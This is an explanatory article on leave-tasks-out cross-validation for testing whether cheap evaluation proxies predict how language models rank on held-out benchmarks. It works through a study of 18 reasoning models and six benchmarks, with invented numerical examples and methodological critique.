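# Leave-tasks-out cross-validation: testing whether an evaluation proxy transfers to new benchmarks and new models

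## What an evaluation proxy is, and what it means for one to transfer

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which AI developers use to compare models. Many benchmarks are slow or expensive to run, so researchers look for an *evaluation proxy*, a cheaper measurement of a model that predicts its score on such a benchmark, or at least its rank among other models. They usually pick a proxy because it agrees with scores they already have, and then want to use it on a benchmark they have not run. Leave-tasks-out cross-validation tests whether this works by setting some whole benchmarks aside, picking the proxy using the others, and checking how well it predicts results on the ones set aside.

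### The decision behind a proxy

Suppose a team can afford to train only one large language model and has to rank 25 candidate collections of text (corpora) before training it. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) studied a version of this problem with a known answer in *DataDecide*. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 sizes and three random seeds (the numbers that fix a model's starting weights and the order of its data). Ranking the corpora with models of 150 million parameters gave the same winner as the largest models, which have 1 billion parameters, in about 80% of pairwise comparisons. A team facing the real decision cannot run this check, because it would have to train the large model on every corpus, which is the expense it wants to avoid.

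Choosing among finished models raises the same problem, because evaluation can be expensive. According to figures in *EarlyEval* (2026), a single pass over SWE-bench Multimodal, a test of software repair that includes screenshots, cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three models. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one AI agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800 in fees. Some evaluations also need human experts or outside experiments, and small or half-trained models can have scores on a hard benchmark that are too close to rank them. Both points come from *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), whose study of 18 models and six benchmarks is the main worked example of leave-tasks-out cross-validation.

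A common proxy is cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. Loss falls smoothly during training, but two models with nearly the same loss can have very different abilities. Magnusson and colleagues also tried the average probability that a small model gives to the correct answer, which can differ between two models even when both answer incorrectly. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's answers to 100 questions from quicker tests to predict its scores on benchmarks that require many steps of tool use. Patel and colleagues run expert-written solutions through a model and compute statistics on how well it predicts each token.

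### The score matrix and the two directions of transfer

A *score matrix* is a table with a row for each model, a column for each benchmark, and the model's score on that benchmark in each cell. Each column is a *task*, meaning a whole benchmark treated as a single unit. Real score matrices have gaps. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tries to fill in the missing cells of a public matrix of 84 models by 133 benchmarks. In *ModelLens*, Cai, Mo and colleagues (2026) gathered 1.62 million records on 47,000 models and 9,600 datasets. Even if every record filled a different cell, they would cover less than half of one percent of that table.

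A proxy *transfers* when it still ranks models well outside the part of the matrix used to choose it. It can transfer to a new column, which is a new benchmark for familiar models, or to a new row, which is a newly released model on a familiar benchmark. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), for instance, the held-out rows stand for models that nobody has evaluated yet. A practitioner may well need both kinds of transfer at once.

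Here is an invented matrix with five models, three tasks and two candidate proxies, P and Q. Each proxy gives one number per model, and a higher number is supposed to mean a better model.

| Model | Algebra | Science | Coding | Proxy P | Proxy Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 68 | 44 | 0.71 | 3.1 |
| B | 74 | 65 | 29 | 0.66 | 2.8 |
| C | 61 | 57 | 58 | 0.60 | 3.4 |
| D | 50 | 49 | 35 | 0.52 | 1.9 |
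| E | 38 | 41 | 51 | 0.45 | 2.2 |

P ranks the models A, B, C, D, E, which matches their true order on algebra and science. On coding, the true order is C, E, A, D, B, so P is nearly useless there. Someone who had tested P only on algebra and science could not have known this.

### Two ways to score a ranking

*Spearman correlation*, written ρ, puts a number on the agreement between two rankings. Rank the models by the proxy, rank them again by the benchmark, and let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of model $i$. With $n$ models and no ties,

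$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

(With ties, ρ is the ordinary Pearson correlation computed on the ranks.) It runs from 1 for identical rankings to -1 for reversed ones. For P on coding:

| Model | Rank by P | Rank on coding | $d$ | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | -2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 5 | -3 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 26, so ρ = 1 - (6 × 26)/(5 × 24) = -0.3. On algebra and science, every difference is zero, so ρ is 1.

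*Decision accuracy* is the share of pairs that the proxy puts in the right order. Magnusson and colleagues defined it for pairs of corpora, and it works the same way for pairs of models. If $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of pairs, $y$ the true score and $\hat{y}$ the predicted one,

$$\text{decision accuracy} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(A,B)\in\mathcal{P}} \mathbb{I}\big(\operatorname{sign}(\hat{y}_A-\hat{y}_B)=\operatorname{sign}(y_A-y_B)\big),$$

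where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the two signs match and 0 if they do not. Five models make ten pairs. On coding, P gets four of them right (A over B, A over D, C over D, C over E), for a decision accuracy of 0.4. Coin flips would average 0.5. The measure is close kin to Kendall's τ, another rank correlation: without ties, τ is twice the decision accuracy minus one, here -0.2.

Neither correlation nor decision accuracy measures how much performance is lost when a proxy leads to the wrong choice. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) constructs two evaluators for three candidates on three tasks, both with a Pearson correlation of about .954 with the true success rates. Picking a candidate for each task by the first evaluator loses .067 of success rate on average against the best choice, while picking by the second loses .200. Decision accuracy can also be high when the top choice is bad. The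 25 corpora of DataDecide make 300 pairs, and a proxy that ranked the worst corpus first but ordered the rest correctly would get only 24 of them wrong. Its decision accuracy would be 0.92, even though a team that followed its top choice would train on the worst corpus.

Real matrices can be uneven across columns, as the invented one is, and averaging over tasks can hide much of that unevenness. Patel and colleagues ranked their 18 models by loss on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. The correlation with benchmark scores had an absolute value of 0.54 on SuperGPQA and 0.52 on MMLU-Pro, both broad tests of knowledge, but only 0.25 on both GPQA, which has science questions, and USACO, which has programming problems.

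### Cross-validation

The standard way to avoid overestimating a predictor's performance is to test it on data that wasn't used to build it. Arlot and Celisse (2009), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, date this concern to the early 1930s, when Larson noticed that an algorithm looks better than it is when tested on the data used to train it. The simplest method is to split the data once, train on one part and score on the other, which is called a hold-out. Cross-validation repeats this over several splits, called *folds*, and averages the scores. Leave-one-out holds out each data point once, while leave-p-out holds out every possible set of p points in turn. V-fold cross-validation takes less computation because it cuts the data into V parts and holds out each part once.

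For a proxy, "training" can be as simple as choosing one candidate from a list, and the data points can be tasks. Take P and Q again. Q has a ρ of 0.6 on algebra, 0.6 on science and 0.5 on coding. Let the rule be to take whichever proxy has the higher average ρ on the held-in tasks, and hold out one task at a time:

| Held-out task | Average ρ of P on the other two | Average ρ of Q on the other two | Choice | ρ on the held-out task |
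|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1.00 | 0.60 | P | -0.3 |
| Science | 0.35 | 0.55 | Q | 0.6 |
| Algebra | 0.35 | 0.55 | Q | 0.6 |

The cross-validated score is the average of the last column, 0.30, while P and Q each average 0.57 over the three tasks. The lower figure measures how well the rule for choosing a proxy works on a task that wasn't used to make the choice, which is the situation someone with a new benchmark faces.

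Held-out data can stand in for new data only under certain conditions. Arlot and Celisse give the usual ones, which are that the data points are independent and come from the same source. Benchmarks fit these conditions badly because researchers pick them by hand and some are more closely related than others. Two mathematics contests, for example, have more in common with each other than either has with a test of booking flights. So even a careful leave-tasks-out score is most informative about how well a proxy will transfer to new benchmarks that resemble the old ones.

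### The unit held out has to match the claim

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, explain how the way data is split can inflate measured accuracy. In their example, an algorithm diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, two patients walk at 0.6 and 0.2, and there are ten recordings of each person. If the recordings are split at random, the training data includes recordings of everyone in the test set. The algorithm can then identify each person by speed, look up the diagnosis and reach 100% accuracy. If whole people are held out instead, accuracy falls to roughly 50%, which is what a doctor could expect with a new patient. When Saeb and colleagues used real data from two people's phone sensors to classify activities such as sitting and walking, the error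 was 2% with random splitting and 27% with splitting by person.

Leaving out questions tests whether a proxy works on new questions from the same benchmark, which is often easy because those questions resemble the ones used to build it. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that small subsets of whole benchmarks predicted how models compare on unseen questions almost as well as on the questions the subsets were drawn from. This is useful to someone who wants a shorter version of an existing benchmark, but it isn't evidence that a proxy will work on a different one.

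Leaving out models tests whether a proxy transfers to new models. Song and colleagues hold out one of 14 models at a time, use the other 13 to choose 100 questions and fit the predictor, and then predict the held-out model's score. Averaged over four target benchmarks, ρ is 0.81 and pairwise accuracy is 84%. But each target benchmark stays the same across folds, and the method needs the other 13 models' scores on it. The result therefore supports using the proxy for a fifteenth model of a similar kind. It doesn't show that the proxy would work for a fifth benchmark. Testing that requires leaving out tasks.

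How well a predictor appears to work depends on which unit is held out. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) predicted scores from 56,143 records of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. Each record gave the model's family and size, the task, and the number of worked examples in the prompt. With a random split, their best predictor explained more than 95% of the variance in scores. This is an easy test, because the predictor may already have the same model's scores on the same task with one and three worked examples, and need only fill in the score for two. When Ye and colleagues held out all records that combined certain model families with certain tasks, the figure fell to 86%. Even then, the predictor had seen each of those families on other tasks and each of those tasks with other families.

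The drop is much steeper in ModelLens, a system that ranks models from public records and written descriptions. Cai and colleagues scored it with a version of Kendall's τ that gives extra weight to the top of the ranking, and compared the system with an earlier method, ZAP.

| What the researchers held out | ModelLens | ZAP |
|---|---|---|
| Random cells of the matrix | 0.868 | 0.763 |
| Whole datasets | 0.745 | 0.253 |
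| Whole models | 0.402 | 0.307 |

The three tests cover different datasets and models, so the split may not account for the whole difference. Still, 0.868 would be a very poor guide for ranking newly released models. Neither direction is always harder. ModelLens does worst on new models and ZAP does worst on new datasets, so a good score in one direction can't replace a test in the other.

To interpret a transfer figure, such as the 0.30 for the rule that chose between P and Q, a reader therefore needs to know three things. The first is whether the researchers held out questions, tasks, models or some combination. The second is which choices they made after seeing the results, since someone who chose between P and Q after looking at all three columns could have reported 0.57. The third is how much the figure would change with another sample of tasks, models or seeds. For example, if the coding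 task were replaced with a geometry test that orders the five models as algebra does, the same rule would pick P in every fold and score 1.0.

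## The procedure step by step, in a study of 18 models and six benchmarks

Patel and colleagues compute 80 candidate metrics from expert solutions, pick or combine some of them using four benchmarks, and test the result on the other two. They repeat this for 300 different splits of the data. They report an average ρ of 0.81 between their best proxies and the scores of 18 models on benchmarks not used to choose those proxies.

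### The scores to predict

The 18 models are open-weight reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. They range from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters and cover six base families and six kinds of post-training (the later training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable model). Their variety is limited, though, because nine of the 18 start from Qwen3 base models and five others learned from the outputs of one larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

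The researchers also ran a nineteenth model, Ministral-3-14B-Reasoning, but dropped it because its scores were erratic. On some benchmarks it did worse than the 3-billion-parameter model in the same series, which they attributed to their own implementation or to a lack of reproducibility. Testing a proxy against faulty scores makes little sense, but the researchers excluded the model after seeing its scores.

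| Benchmark | What the study uses | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 30 |
| HMMT | Competition mathematics, from three contests | 93 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 448 |
| USACO | Competitive programming | 307 |
| MMLU-Pro | Computer science and engineering questions only | 1,379 |
| SuperGPQA | Hard questions from outside science and engineering | 382 |

The scores form a complete matrix of 18 models by six benchmarks, and each score is an average over five runs with different decoding seeds. On the team's four H100 processors, one run through 100 problems takes about two hours. At that rate, five runs through all 2,639 problems would take about 260 hours for a single model. Once the expert solutions exist, computing the proxy metrics takes less than five minutes per evaluation.

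### From an expert's solution to 80 numbers

The method depends on a hunch that a model can be partly competent at a task it still fails. Patel (2026), in *Forecasting How Good a Language Model Will Be*, gives the example of a model that can't yet solve a hard mathematics problem but may still assign high probability to some of the crucial steps once the earlier ones are in its context. A benchmark score would record only the failure. Patel also expects that a handful of worked solutions will always be easier to get than a full benchmark.

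The "experts" in this study are three strong open-weight models, Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-Next-80B. Patel and colleagues had them write solutions to the benchmark problems, and kept even the solutions that ended in a wrong answer, since real experts make mistakes too. They then ran each problem and its solution through the model they wanted to rank. Without generating any text, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each position in the solution, and the researchers compared these probabilities with the token the expert wrote. They used only the last 1,000 tokens of each solution, because this worked better than using all of it.

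They compute ten metrics at every token. In the table, $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the expert's token.

| Token-level metric | Value at one token |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $-\log p$ |
| Top-k accuracy, for k = 1, 2, 3 and 5 (four metrics) | 1 if the expert's token is among the model's k most probable tokens, otherwise 0 |
| Entropy | How evenly the model spreads its probability, from 0 to 1 |
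| Rank | Place of the expert's token in the model's list, most probable first |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 divided by the rank |
| Margin | Probability of the model's top token, minus $p$ |
| Wrong-confidence | Probability of the model's top token if the expert wrote a different one, otherwise 0 |

A plain average over the solution would give most of its weight to punctuation and common words, which nearly all models predict well. The researchers therefore average each metric in eight ways. One treats all tokens alike (uniform weighting). The others weight each token by $p$, by $1-p$ (which they call expert disagreement), by the entropy $H$, by $1-H$, by the token's frequency in the expert solutions, by one minus that frequency, or by a bell curve that favours tokens whose loss is close to the solution's average. Ten metrics under eight weightings make 80 candidates. For candidate $j$, with metric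 $m_{j,t}$ and weight $w_{j,t}$ at token $t$, the value on one solution is

$$\Phi_j = \frac{\sum_t s_j\, m_{j,t}\, w_{j,t}}{\sum_t w_{j,t}},$$

where $s_j$ is +1 or -1, set so that a higher value should mean a better model. For cross-entropy, for example, $s_j$ is -1.

Here is an invented example, with four tokens from the end of an expert's solution:

| Expert's token | $p$ | Was it the model's top choice? | $1-p$ |
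|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.90 | yes | 0.10 |
| remainder | 0.30 | no | 0.70 |
| is | 0.95 | yes | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.40 | yes | 0.60 |

With uniform weighting, top-1 accuracy is 3/4, or 0.75. Weighting by $1-p$ gives (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.60)/1.45, or 0.52, because the one missed token has a large weight. Weighting by $p$ gives 2.25/2.55, or 0.88. These three of the 80 candidates all come from a single pass through the same text.

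The researchers average each candidate over all the problems in a benchmark and over the three experts. Each cell of the score matrix then has 80 numbers alongside the score.

Here a model gets a different proxy value on each benchmark, because the value comes from solutions to that benchmark's problems, whereas the invented proxies P and Q had one number per model. Only the formula, such as top-1 accuracy weighted by $1-p$, carries over to a held-out task, and the researchers compute its value from that task's solutions. Someone with a new benchmark would therefore need its problems and some worked solutions, but no scores.

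Models from different families split text into tokens differently, which complicates comparisons between them. A thousand tokens may cover more text for one model than for another, and guessing a long token is harder than guessing a short one. The definitions adjust only the entropy metric for vocabulary size.

### One fold from start to finish

Patel and colleagues hold out two of the six benchmarks at a time, which gives 15 folds, one for each possible pair. Each benchmark is held out in five folds, once with each of the others.

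In each fold they also draw 60% of the 18 models at random and use only those models' scores to choose the proxy. Sixty percent of 18 is 10.8, so presumably they draw 11. They repeat the draw with 20 split seeds, which makes 15 × 20 = 300 selections for each method and 100 test results for each benchmark.

Take the fold that holds out GPQA and USACO, and suppose that the method is to choose the single best candidate. One run goes like this:

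1. Draw 11 models.
2. For each of the 80 candidates, rank the 11 models by that candidate on AIME, and compute ρ against their AIME scores. Do the same on HMMT, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA.
3. Average the four correlations for each candidate, and keep the candidate with the highest average.
4. Compute that candidate for all 18 models on the expert solutions to GPQA, and compute ρ against all 18 GPQA scores.
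5. Do the same for USACO, and average the two correlations.

The run uses the 108 cells of the score matrix as follows:

| | Four held-in tasks | Two held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 11 models in the draw | 44 scores, for choosing the proxy | 22 scores, for testing it |
| 7 other models | 28 scores, unused | 14 scores, for testing it |

No score is used both to choose the proxy and to test it, so the procedure tests transfer to new tasks. It is a weaker test of transfer to new models, because 11 of the 18 models in the final ranking were also used to choose the proxy.

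The paper describes the draw only as random, with fixed seeds. It mentions no balancing by size or family, and without balancing, a draw of 11 models could include anywhere from two to all nine of the Qwen3-based models. It is also unclear whether a given seed picks the same models in every fold. Repeating the study exactly would require getting these details from the code, for which the paper names a repository, McGill-NLP/proxy-metrics.

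### Four ways to turn the metrics into a ranking

The simplest ranker is the one in the walk-through, which picks one candidate out of 80.

A second ranker adds up three candidates, each multiplied by a coefficient. The researchers try all 82,160 ways to choose three candidates from 80, and for each triplet they try a range of positive and negative coefficients, with ratios up to 1,000 in size. Only the ratios matter, because doubling all three coefficients leaves the ranking unchanged. Even with just ten settings for each of the two ratios, the researchers would be using 44 scores to choose among more than eight million combinations. A search that large can easily find a combination that fits those scores by luck, so the combination's held-in correlation is weak evidence of how good it is.

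The other two rankers are versions of RankSVM, a method that learns from pairs. Within a task, every two models with different scores make a pair with a known winner. Eleven models make 55 pairs, so four tasks give up to 220. The linear version gives each model the score $\mathbf{w}\cdot\Phi$, a weighted sum of all 80 candidates, and looks for weights that put the winner of each pair ahead by a clear margin. In its standard form, it minimises

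$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mathbf{w}\rVert^2 + C\sum_{i \succ j}\max\big(0,\; 1-\mathbf{w}\cdot(\Phi_i-\Phi_j)\big),$$

where $i \succ j$ means that model $i$ beat model $j$ on the benchmark. If the winner is ahead by 1 or more, the pair adds nothing to the sum. A winner ahead by 0.3 adds 0.7, and a winner that trails by 0.5 adds 1.5. The term $\lVert \mathbf{w}\rVert^2$ keeps the weights small. Something has to, because there are 80 weights to set and the 220 pairs come from only 44 scores.

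The kernel version (RBF RankSVM) scores a model by how closely its 80 numbers resemble those of the models used for fitting. This lets it learn curved relationships, where a metric helps only up to a point. Both versions have settings such as $C$, which balances small weights against correctly ordered pairs. The paper does not report how these settings were chosen.

### Results on the held-out benchmarks

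Patel and colleagues compare the four rankers with two baselines. One is the model's loss on 10 million tokens of FineWeb, a collection of web text. The other is rBridge, a method from *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025). It also measures loss on an expert model's reasoning, but gives more weight to the tokens the expert was confident about.

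| Method | Average ρ on held-out tasks | Lowest task | Highest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb loss | 0.36 | 0.25 (GPQA, HMMT, USACO) | 0.54 (SuperGPQA) |
| rBridge | 0.33 | 0.13 (HMMT) | 0.55 (SuperGPQA) |
| Single metric | 0.54 ± 0.08 | 0.42 (HMMT) | 0.64 (SuperGPQA) |
| Three metrics | 0.78 ± 0.06 | 0.68 (HMMT) | 0.86 (GPQA) |
| RankSVM, kernel | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.75 (AIME) | 0.87 (MMLU-Pro) |
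| RankSVM, linear | 0.81 ± 0.04 | 0.73 (AIME, HMMT) | 0.88 (MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA) |

The ± is the standard deviation over the 20 split seeds. The baselines have none because they involve no selection.

If scores and proxy values roughly follow a normal distribution, a ρ of 0.81 corresponds to a decision accuracy of about 81%, 0.54 to about 69%, and 0.36 to about 62%. Eighteen models make 153 pairs, so the best rankers would rank about 29 pairs incorrectly and FineWeb loss about 58.

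Most of the improvement comes from combining a few metrics. Going from one metric to three adds 0.24, and going from three to a weighted sum of all 80 adds only 0.03 more. The kernel version does no better on average than the linear one, so there is little sign here that nonlinear relationships help. The three-metric proxy seems better for anyone who wants to see what they are measuring, since it is only slightly less accurate.

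All four rankers do worst on one or both of the mathematics contests, AIME and HMMT, which are also the shortest tests. Part of the shortfall may therefore come from noise in the benchmark scores, which no proxy could predict.

The per-task figures average the absolute value of ρ, so a perfectly reversed ranking would count as a perfect one. This is just a convenience for the loss baselines, whose raw correlations are negative because lower loss should go with higher scores (-0.52 for FineWeb loss on MMLU-Pro). It can slightly inflate the results for the four rankers, which are supposed to get the direction right. The overall averages equal the averages of the per-task figures, so either they also use absolute values or reversals were too rare to matter. Using absolute values makes almost no difference at 0.8, but it matters near zero. A random ranking of 18 models has an average absolute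 ρ of about 0.19, so rBridge's 0.13 on HMMT is no better than chance.

### Why the loss baselines do so badly

Loss on web text mostly reflects the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after that stage, but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Patel and colleagues measured loss on finished models, so later training could have changed it, but that training doesn't aim to predict web pages better. Their list includes Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-Cascade-8B, which are the same size and start from the same base family but differ in their later training, which web loss is least likely to reflect.

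On MMLU-Pro, plain cross-entropy on the expert solutions, one of the 80 candidates, has an absolute ρ of only 0.27, compared with 0.52 for loss on random web text. Linear RankSVM reached 0.91 using the same expert solutions in a fold that held out MMLU-Pro. So the gain depends heavily on which statistics the researchers compute from the text and how they combine them, not just on replacing web pages with expert solutions.

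rBridge did poorly here, with a ρ of 0.33, but Koh and colleagues designed it for a different job, in which models of up to 1 billion parameters stand in for larger ones during pretraining. On the 25 corpora of DataDecide, using models with fewer than 100 million parameters, it put 80.8% of pairs in the right order. The small models in that test differ mainly in their training data, while the 18 models here also differ in size, architecture and post-training. The low ρ shows that rBridge does not carry over to comparing these 18 models, but it does not undermine the pretraining results. rBridge also needs the expert's own token probabilities, which rules out human experts and most closed models, whereas the 80 candidates need only the expert's text.

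The comparison isn't entirely even, because the rankers learn from the scores of 11 models on four benchmarks, while the baselines are fixed formulas. Some of the gap between 0.36 and 0.81 comes from that extra information, but it's hard to tell how much because the study has no ranker that learns from the same scores using loss alone.

### Which metrics the selection favours

When the ranker may pick only one candidate, it picks top-1 accuracy weighted towards rare tokens in 32% of the 300 selections, top-1 accuracy with uniform weights in 16%, rank weighted by expert disagreement in 12%, and top-5 accuracy with uniform weights in 7%. If all 80 candidates were equally likely to be picked, each would be picked 1.25% of the time. Most are never picked.

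Patel and colleagues think rare tokens separate models best because they include variable names in code, technical terms in science and key quantities in mathematics. This is plausible, but the formula may not support it. The weight is one minus the token's frequency. If frequency means a token's share of all the tokens in the solutions, even a very common token with a 4% share has a weight of 0.96, compared with almost 1 for a token that appears once. Top-1 accuracy with these weights would be nearly identical to top-1 accuracy with uniform weights, and the two together would account for 48% of the wins. The rare-token explanation works only if the researchers rescaled the frequencies, which they don't mention in their definition.

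The three-metric ranker picks different metrics most often. Entropy weighted by entropy has a share of 0.16, and top-5 accuracy weighted towards common tokens has 0.14. If these are shares of all 900 picks (three in each of 300 runs), the entropy metric appears in almost half of the triplets. The authors suggest that the two complement each other, because the first measures the model where it is least sure how to continue and the second measures its competence on easy tokens. They also link the uncertain points to other researchers' work on "forking tokens", where a line of reasoning can branch and where most of the signal in reinforcement learning arises. They add that the counts show where the ranking signal is but don't explain why the proxy works.

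The entropy metric depends on how the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, not on which token the expert wrote next. The expert's text serves only as input, so the metric does not measure agreement with an expert. It could partly reflect how a model was post-trained, if some recipes make models more confident in general. That would be useful for ranking these 18 models, but it might mislead on a model with a new recipe.

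The single metric that wins most often across the 300 selections also wins when all six benchmarks and all 18 models are used to choose. The paper treats this as a sign that the procedure has found a real signal and isn't overfitting to the held-in tasks. It is some evidence for that, but the selections are far from independent. Any two folds share at least two held-in tasks, and two random draws of 11 models from 18 share between six and seven models on average. Some stability would appear even if the winning metric fit these particular models and benchmarks only by luck. The counts do show that the choice doesn't depend on any one benchmark or a few of the models. A stable choice can still be mediocre, as the single metric's average ρ of 0.54 shows.

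### The limits that the authors give

Patel and colleagues call their population of 18 models modest. They also leave open whether the method works for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. Only one of the 18, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is one. All six benchmarks test reasoning, and the researchers did not try the method on long documents, open-ended writing, translation or agent tasks. The lack of agent tasks is a serious gap because agent benchmarks are expensive to run.

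They also did not study what happens with weaker experts. The choice of experts may also favour some models over others. One of the three experts, Qwen3-Next-80B, comes from the same developer as the base models of 12 of the 18 models (nine built on Qwen3 and three on the older Qwen2.5). A model may be good at predicting text from a closely related model whether or not it can solve the problem. Averaging over three experts should reduce this effect, but the paper doesn't give separate results for each expert, which would show how large it is.

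No single metric is best for every purpose. In a second experiment, the researchers used models of 4 million to 90 million parameters to rank the 25 DataDecide corpora. The best metric was top-5 accuracy weighted towards common tokens, which reached a decision accuracy above 0.85 using about a hundred-thousandth of the large model's training compute. In a third experiment, they forecast one model's later accuracy on ten easier benchmarks from early points in its training. Nine of the ten forecasts used some form of top-k accuracy, but with six different weightings among them.

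The authors expect the best metric to depend on the held-in benchmarks, the models and the settings of the selection procedure, but say they did not systematically test how much each matters. The 0.81 is therefore best read as a score for the whole procedure, which includes choosing a metric again in every fold. It doesn't show how well any particular metric or set of weights from the study would work on a seventh benchmark.

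## Choosing which tasks to hold out, and how many

The 0.81 comes from holding out two benchmarks at a time, but Patel and colleagues could have held out any number K from one to five. With six tasks and 11 models in each draw, the options look like this:

| K | Folds | Tasks left for selection | Scores left for selection | Folds that hold out any given task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 55 | 1 |
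| 2 | 15 | 4 | 44 | 5 |
| 3 | 20 | 3 | 33 | 10 |
| 4 | 15 | 2 | 22 | 10 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 11 | 5 |

A larger K makes the test harder because it leaves fewer tasks for choosing the proxy. It doesn't add benchmarks to the test, since every task is held out in turn whatever K is. Arlot and Celisse point out that cross-validation estimates how well a method does with the smaller amount of data that remains after some is held out. A team that has scores on six benchmarks and wants a proxy for a seventh will use all six to choose it. K = 1 is closest to that situation, and a higher K will usually underestimate how well the proxy will do. The drawback of K = 1 is that each task is tested with only one set of held-in tasks, so the team can't see how much the result depends on which tasks are used to choose the proxy.

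### What happens as K rises

Patel and colleagues varied both K and the share of models used for selection. The linear ranker's average ρ is 0.81 with K = 2 and 60% of the models, and 0.74 with K = 3 and 50%. The second setting uses nine of the 18 models, which leaves the ranker 27 scores to learn from instead of 44. The drop of 0.07 comes from both changes together.

At K = 5, where only one benchmark is used for selection, ρ falls to between 0.36 and 0.70, depending on the share of models. (The paper gives this range just after turning to the three-metric ranker, so it is unclear which ranker the range describes.) The bottom of the range is no better than ranking the models by their loss on web text. The paper explains that one task can't separate metrics that generalise from metrics that happen to work on that task.

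The number of scores matters too. The sweep goes down to 20% of the models, or about four of the 18. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a worthless metric has a 1 in 24 chance of ranking them perfectly. Among 80 independent worthless metrics, about three would do so.

### The classical case for holding out most of the data

A result in statistics seems to favour a large K. *Linear Model Selection by Cross-validation* (Shao, 1993) studied the choice among linear models, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of variables. With leave-one-out, the probability of picking the model that predicts best does not approach 1 as the dataset grows. Shao's remedy is to increase the share of data held out as the dataset grows, so that it approaches 100%.

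Arlot and Celisse explain why this works. Suppose two models contain every variable that matters, and one also contains some useless ones. With plenty of training data, the useless variables do so little harm that noise in the validation score hides the difference between the models. Training on less data widens the gap because the useless variables do more harm, and validating on more data reduces the noise.

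The theorem requires the training set to keep growing even while its share of the data shrinks, so it isn't a good argument for K = 5 with six benchmarks. Someone with 160 tasks could hold out 145 and still have 15 to select with, but holding out five of six leaves only one. The result also depends on the kind of model. *Consistency of Cross Validation* (Yang, 2007) shows that in nonparametric regression, which doesn't fix the shape of the relationship in advance, the training part can be as large as the validation part, and sometimes larger.

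More importantly, Shao studies how to choose a model using held-out scores, whereas Patel and colleagues use the held-out tasks only to estimate how well a choice they have already made works. For estimation, Arlot and Celisse find that small hold-outs usually do best when the signal is strong. Shao's argument matters more for using the held-out results to choose between the linear and kernel rankers, which tie at 0.81. For a headline figure from six tasks, K = 1 or K = 2 seems reasonable, with K = 3 used to check how quickly the result gets worse as more tasks are held out.

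### Related benchmarks and block hold-out

AIME and HMMT are both mathematics competitions, but the analysis so far treats all six benchmarks as separate tasks. AIME is held out in five of the 15 folds, and HMMT is held in for four of those five. A good result on AIME in those four folds shows that the proxy transfers from one mathematics competition to another, which is a much weaker claim than transfer to a new kind of task.

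GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA overlap mainly in format. All three consist of hard multiple-choice questions, but the subsets that Patel and colleagues used cover different subjects. MMLU-Pro, with its computer science questions, may be closer in subject to USACO, the programming contest, than to the other two.

Statisticians have a similar problem with time series, where neighbouring observations resemble each other. Arlot and Celisse describe the usual fix, which is to drop from the training data everything close to the held-out point. Benchmarks have no dates to measure closeness by, so the equivalent is to sort them into blocks and hold out a whole block at a time. Here are the folds for two reasonable ways of sorting the six:

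| Grouping | Held out | Held in |
|---|---|---|
| By format | AIME, HMMT | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA, USACO |
| By format | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA | AIME, HMMT, USACO |
| By format | USACO | AIME, HMMT, GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA |
| By subject | AIME, HMMT | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA, USACO |
| By subject | MMLU-Pro, USACO | AIME, HMMT, GPQA, SuperGPQA |
| By subject | GPQA | AIME, HMMT, MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA, USACO |
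| By subject | SuperGPQA | AIME, HMMT, GPQA, MMLU-Pro, USACO |

Ordinary leave-two-out rarely gives this kind of separation. Each draw of models produces 30 held-out results, two from each of the 15 folds. Under the format grouping, only seven of the 30 have no related benchmark among the held-in tasks: one for AIME, one for HMMT and five for USACO. The three multiple-choice benchmarks always have a related benchmark in the held-in set, because holding out two tasks leaves at least one of the three held in. The published 0.81 therefore mostly measures transfer to benchmarks related to a held-in one.

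Checking how much this matters would take little work. One of the 15 folds already holds out both AIME and HMMT, so the researchers could compare AIME's ρ in that fold with its ρ in the other four folds that hold out AIME. A clearly lower ρ when both are held out would suggest that fitting on HMMT had raised AIME's ρ in the other folds. The paper's per-task figures average all five folds, so they don't show this difference.

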